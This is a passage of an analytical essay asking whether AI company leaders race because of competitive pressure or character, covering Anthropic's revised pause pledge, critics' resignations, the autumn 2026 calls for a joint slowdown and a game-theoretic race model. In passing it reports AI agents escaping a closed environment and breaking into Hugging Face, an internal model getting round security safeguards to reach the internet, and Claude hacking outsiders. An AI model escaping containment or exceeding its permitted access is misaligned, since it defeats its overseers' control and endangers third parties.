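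Karnofsky also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. But in a prisoner's dilemma, too, each side gains by exploiting the other's restraint. His claim matters more if those companies would also refuse a joint pause. In Alexander's lake example, every owner would rather everyone used filters than no one did. If some AI companies prefer an unrestricted race, they are not caught in a trap, and a character explanation may fit them well.

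He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself to pause, and says the company "is responsible for that". Like OpenAI with its promise of 20% of its computing power, Anthropic gained trust from a pledge that its leaders later called unrealistic. Anthropic at least announced the change and gave its reasons before the pledge had required it to pause, but by then the pledge had helped its reputation for more than two years.

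### What the critics blame

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

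Despite his language, Coxon mainly blamed incentives. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concluded that the exchange exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap". Yet Coxon and Hubinger worked under the same pressure and held similar fears, and only Coxon left, so the trap does not by itself explain their choices.

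Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and left about two years later, blames incentives for what looks like a character flaw. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Amodei and his staff as sincere and altruistic. But Anthropic justifies staying ahead by claiming that its rivals are less trustworthy, which gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of them. A kinder view of Altman would make Anthropic's speed harder to defend. Coxon also spoke of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

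This distrust can be strong. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Amodei called some of Altman's statements "straight up lies" in a staff memo that leaked in March 2026. He may well have been right, given what others have testified about Altman. Zarkesh's argument requires only that Anthropic's leaders would lose something by giving up their suspicion, so it can hold even if the suspicion is correct.

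Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, blames both the circumstances and the people. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says he is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one could do it more safely than a competitor. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances", and he thinks Anthropic's leaders fail by that standard. Soares writes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei began arguing that Coxon's main concern was not Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Competition may discourage a chief executive from answering such a question plainly, but it does not force him to misdescribe a former employee's views.

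The harshest charge came in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signatories, including Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, called on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

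This is a character explanation, because it attributes Anthropic's conduct to ambition and recklessness. In the preamble, the signatories concede that the company's rivals are racing too, but say that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to advance its interests. They also say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. That is wrong about the February change, because Anthropic published the new text, a list of changes and its reasons. "Quietly" better describes a change in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, when it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. However, Anthropic (2026) publicly lists that revision as well.

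The share offering adds to the pressure not to pause. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can sell them within minutes of hearing that it will pause, and employees' savings fall with the price. OpenAI was preparing an offering too, which gave Anthropic's leaders a competitive reason to raise money this way. But they still chose to take on shareholders who might make a pause harder, much as Altman had created the financial dependence that later protected him.

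### Amodei's defence

In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine reasons for doubt. Four concerned its expansion, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Two concerned its rules: the February revision and a separate compliance framework that is not binding for models used only internally. The other three were a letter to Congress that Anthropic later partly withdrew, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

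*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and assesses Amodei's long reply. Amodei called the expansion ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. He defended both sets of rules as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better, but did not think an occasional error showed the company was careless.

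His main argument was the "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly shows that this is possible and so puts pressure on its rivals to raise their standards. He wrote that he had learned repeatedly that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Much of what Calvin criticised, including the growth, follows from this strategy.

Some evidence supports him. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and eleven companies have now done so. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic says that some rivals have also copied its filters against biological weapons. However, a weaker policy may spread in the same way, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the February revision as an excuse. Karnofsky replies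 that little would be lost, since he does not expect such a policy to make any leading developer slow down substantially on its own.

Amodei also listed choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic business. They included support for California's safety law, strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for export controls, a dispute with the US Department of War, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He thought they "far outweigh" Calvin's examples.

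In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software. The delay was short. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. How far the delay set Anthropic back depends on how close its rivals were to a comparable model. If none was close, the delay shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a model while they were ahead, but not whether they would do so in a close contest.

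The dispute with the Department of War is more telling because a rival faced the same choice. Anthropic wanted to limit military use of its models over concerns including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When Anthropic failed to reach a deal, Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. Anthropic accepted a serious commercial threat that OpenAI avoided, but the immediate cost is uncertain. Goldman reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had just grown by 36% in two weeks, and that the military was still using Claude to identify targets in Iran.

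Anthropic's support for state laws is harder to weigh. Amodei says that when regulation was unpopular, the company argued for a stronger California law than the one that passed. But its later draft bill would have overridden much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the draft left out newer ideas because staff were still working out how to turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this defence inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it wants.

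Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly and sees no "nefarious schemes" behind them, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. He calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He thinks Anthropic could solve the remaining problems if they mainly require care and competent management, but that being better than its rivals will not be enough if they are much harder.

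### Where Anthropic differed from its rivals

The answer to Kelley's question about others in the same position depends on the conduct being explained. Anthropic resembles its competitors on whether to slow down alone. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested early in 2026 that no company could do so without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened safety policies, and both are trying to build AI that can improve itself. Competition, or a belief that the founders shared from the beginning, explains these similarities better than any trait unique to Amodei.

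Anthropic behaved differently from OpenAI on military contracts. According to Mowshowitz, it also continued to support export controls after OpenAI had stopped. Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that explains in a structured way why it went ahead with a risky model. Anthropic's policy also rules out contracts that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns, whereas OpenAI had threatened departing employees' equity.

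A sceptic can explain these differences without appealing to character. Anthropic markets itself as the safe company, so it benefits from sacrifices that would not benefit its rivals. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf describes a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic used for marketing. But a reputation for safety does not fully account for a quarrel with the US government, which could have driven away many customers.

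The best evidence of how a company will behave in other settings is how it behaves when it has little to lose by being honest. Anthropic's record here is uneven. It let people misunderstand its commitment to pause, and in a letter to Congress it blamed "misconfiguration", rather than the model's goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. But Hubinger could say publicly that his employer had no plan. The complaints against Anthropic, which concern evasive or flattering public statements, are less serious than the charge by OpenAI's directors that their chief executive had misled them in private.

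Anthropic has moved fairly steadily towards advancing AI capabilities. Zarkesh recalls that the company at first doubted whether it should do research on more capable models at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to think it desirable to push towards self-improving AI. A growing business and closer competition can explain this drift, but a change of leaders cannot, because the founders stayed in charge throughout.

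The differences are large enough to show that leaders affect whom a company sells to, how long it holds back a model and what it discloses, but they do not show that Amodei's leadership has made the race slower than Altman's would have.

### "If we stop, others will not"

Anthropic's central excuse is that its rivals would continue without it. That can be true and still fail to justify what the company does. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals will continue whatever a careful company does, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out of the race. If it joins and its example makes rivals safer, the chance might fall to 18%, and it would have a good reason to take part. If its products make rivals hurry, the chance might rise to 22%. In that case, the rivals' persistence would explain why the company felt it had to compete, but it wouldn't justify the decision,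 because joining made a catastrophe more likely.

Even if the company does have a good effect, the excuse covers only what it must do to have that effect. A company that needs to stay near the front to influence others does not necessarily need to be first. It also has to try to end the race, as Soares argues. Williams and Freund, who are kinder to Anthropic, similarly write that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pressing harder for regulation.

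The excuse is even weaker for a company that helped set the pace. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers models whose answers they could use to train their own. Nobody has measured these effects, and OpenAI and Google would surely have competed without Anthropic. But if Zarkesh is even partly right, Anthropic cites its rivals' speed as a reason for its own when it caused some of that speed.

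Amodei's two main arguments are also in tension. The "race to the top" depends on rivals following Anthropic's example, while the case for dropping the pause assumes that they would not stop if Anthropic did. Both can be true if rivals copy easy safeguards and refuse burdensome ones, but then the race to the top could spread filters and published reports without producing a pause. Anthropic's own promise to match a competitor's better safeguard has a similar limit, since it applies only where the cost is comparable or lower.

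By late November 2026, Anthropic had nonetheless delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to working on safety, as Zarkesh acknowledges. It did so without a binding agreement among its rivals. The company was right that it could not be sure others would stop, but it was evidently able to slow down somewhat before they did.

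## The calls of autumn 2026 for a joint slowdown

Anthropic's delay came at the end of three months in which the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly called for an industry-wide slowdown. If competition is what keeps these leaders from being more careful, they should welcome a slowdown that covers everyone. The autumn of 2026 therefore comes closer than any earlier episode to a direct test of the situational explanation.

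### Who asked for what

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made one of the earliest appeals on 6 September, when he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (reported in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's position is that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but could not do the whole job alone.

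Dario Amodei's appeal followed within a week, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei added that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

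*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Altman, Musk and leaders at Google were among those who agreed with Amodei.

By early December no joint limit bound any of them. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for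 reporting AI incidents.

The companies also acted on their own. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported both delays. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

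### What each explanation predicts

Leaders who would slow down if not for competition can be expected to accept a limit that binds all their rivals, since it removes their reason to hurry. Those who mainly want to win would probably praise restraint in general but avoid any rule that might threaten their position. Signing the White House accord doesn't show which kind of leader someone is, because the deal is voluntary and requires so little that both kinds would sign it.

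Their proposals for legislation are more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. A leader who was only pretending to want restraint would have little reason to ask for so much. However, Anthropic had recently circulated a much weaker bill in Congress. Curi and colleagues also reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out in September that technology companies have often paid lobbyists to oppose what they say in public.

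A company in the lead may also want a limit for selfish reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A trailing company's consent would be better evidence that competition had been the obstacle to slowing down. Altman endorsed a slower pace when, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, but so far he has agreed only to the general idea, not to a rule.

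Amodei's opposition to a complete pause seems to come partly from his rivals' behaviour and partly from his own judgement of what AI is worth. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he values AI's benefits and believes that careful companies can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as regulation and controls on chip exports, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

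### A model of the race

In 2016 the researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of how competition to be first affects safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could develop a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. It also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Precautions take time, so

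score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity, e, which measures how bad that victory seems compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the team is as pleased as if it had won itself. At e = 1 it would as soon have the disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is

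s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The formula follows from the second team's choice. To overtake, it must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever e × s is greater than Δ, and the leader therefore cannot raise its safety above Δ / e without giving its rival a reason to take the risk. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the winner can afford a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

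If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the leader of two teams is ahead by about 0.17 on average, so at an enmity of 1 the average risk of disaster is about 83%. With five teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the risk is higher.

| Average risk of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 83% | 35% |
| Five teams | 92% | 60% |

Nobody can measure a real company's capability or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show how strongly the outcome depends on what the teams think of each other. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 cuts the risk by more than half, even though neither team becomes more capable or better at safety research. Musk, Altman and Amodei each helped to found a company partly because they distrusted whoever was ahead. In the model, such distrust makes a disaster more likely even if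 it is justified, so what competitors believe about each other's character is part of the situation they face.

Enmity also depends on how much the loser stands to lose, so a contract can reduce it without changing how the teams feel about each other. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives a large share of its profits to good causes. If two teams with an enmity of 1 both pledged half their profits, and valued those causes as highly as their own success, their effective enmity would fall to 0.5 and the risk from 83% to 67%.

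Under the same payoffs, a binding safety rule that made every team choose s = 1 would lower every score by the same amount, so the same team would win, but without the disaster. Before two teams with an enmity of 1 know which of them is ahead, racing is worth about 0.08 to each and the rule is worth 0.5, so even bitter rivals should accept the rule at that stage. Once they know, the trailing team gets nothing either way and has no reason to cooperate. The leader would still win under the rule and avoid the disaster, so a leader who refuses it must have some other reason, such as doubting that rivals would obey it or that the danger is real.

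There is also an unflattering possible explanation for Anthropic's delay. In the model, a team with a lead can give up some of it for safety and still win, so even a company that cared a great deal about winning might have delayed in the same way.

### An experiment with paired races

In the model, people calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

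The more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The researchers capped this private risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that a higher cap would make people play more safely and that people's measured risk preferences would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about as often under the 90% cap as under the 60% cap, and their risk preferences did not significantly predict their choices.

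Among the other patterns the researchers looked for, a rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. Other things equal, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The paper's title overstates the strength of this evidence.

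The rival's move was important and risk preferences did not predict anything, and both findings favour a situational explanation. But players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. They made that first choice before their rival had done anything, so it must reflect something they brought with them, perhaps a disposition or a guess about how other people play. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which fits the idea that races select for people willing to take risks.

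Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that governments reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment cannot show that this would work, because all participants competed under the same rules and none played alone or under a joint limit. In the experiment, a setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster caused by one AI company could harm everyone.

### The dispute over motives

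Some commentators think the company leaders' warnings are a trick to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Scott Alexander rejects all three theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

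For his first argument, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This shows that the warnings are reasonable, but a leader can repeat a reasonable warning for selfish reasons. Alexander's second argument addresses motive more directly. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017 he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate.

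Alexander's evidence makes a cynical plot very unlikely, at least in Amodei's case, but it does not settle why these leaders race. A person may sincerely fear a disaster and still race because rivals leave him no choice, or because he thinks only he can prevent it. The 2017 interview also slightly weakens the defense that Amodei is trapped in the race, since he had described it clearly several years before he founded a company that joined it.

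The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that the leaders are sincere. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Each therefore thinks the world will be best served if his own company wins, which corresponds to high enmity in the race model. Cowen writes that they worry about safety, but worry more about "not being the ones to win".

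Cowen proposes spending on computing power as a test, calling it "the real variable to watch", because companies can talk about a pause without spending money, but computing power is expensive. In September that spending was still rising. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. This is good evidence that the companies did not expect a long halt. But a leader who hated the race would also keep buying computing power until an agreement bound everyone, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Cowen's test could therefore distinguish character from competition only after a binding deal, when leaders who had acted under competitive pressure should cut back and those determined to win should look for loopholes.

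How a company uses its computing power may reveal more than how much it buys. It can use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or train a more capable model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models, which would force a slowdown. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic partly meet that standard, though neither company has permanently given up training more capable models.

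Amodei's second essay gives Cowen's account some support, because Amodei concedes in a note that the "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If Anthropic could do much of the same good from second place, being first is partly a preference rather than a necessity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which is not worthwhile if those practices are inadequate.

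### Why a few leaders do not simply agree

Some observers think a joint slowdown should be easier to arrange than talk of an arms race suggests. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all said that AI could be extremely dangerous. These observers argue that the four are rich, clever and persuasive, and could probably win over most of the other people they needed if they decided to pause together, but have hardly tried.

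The argument is a serious challenge to anyone who blames a multipolar trap for the companies' behavior. Four chief executives can meet, even if a thousand fish farmers might never do so. The executives could also use an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only when every competitor has signed it. Bova and colleagues recommend one for their windfall clause. A leader whose only fear is being the first to stop would lose nothing by offering such a contract.

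However, these men cannot act entirely as they choose. Hassabis works for Google, and Altman and Amodei depend on investors who expect growth. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma and notes that AI stocks fell after the September appeals. Still, investor pressure left Altman some choice, since he said at the time that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering.

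Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This is a good reason not to make a private pact, and possibly not to offer an assurance contract without legal advice. A company can still lobby for an exemption or for a law that imposes the same limit on everyone. The US government could have provided either, but Trump has said he will not slow AI down.

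Someone must also check that companies keep to any limit. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mills reports doubts that evaluators are independent, since some have close ties to the industry, and that anyone can audit thousands of AI agents as they work. Evaluators could probably check a delay in training more easily than a claim that a model is safe. They would have to be careful what they told one company about another, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams in a race may take greater risks when they know one another's positions.

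The bluntest objection from American officials concerns China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as Curi and colleagues reported. If he is right, an American halt could give the lead to a government that the companies trust even less than they trust one another. But Amodei argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. Fear of China can therefore explain why he opposes a complete halt, but not why American companies would fail to agree on a measure as modest as the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted alone.
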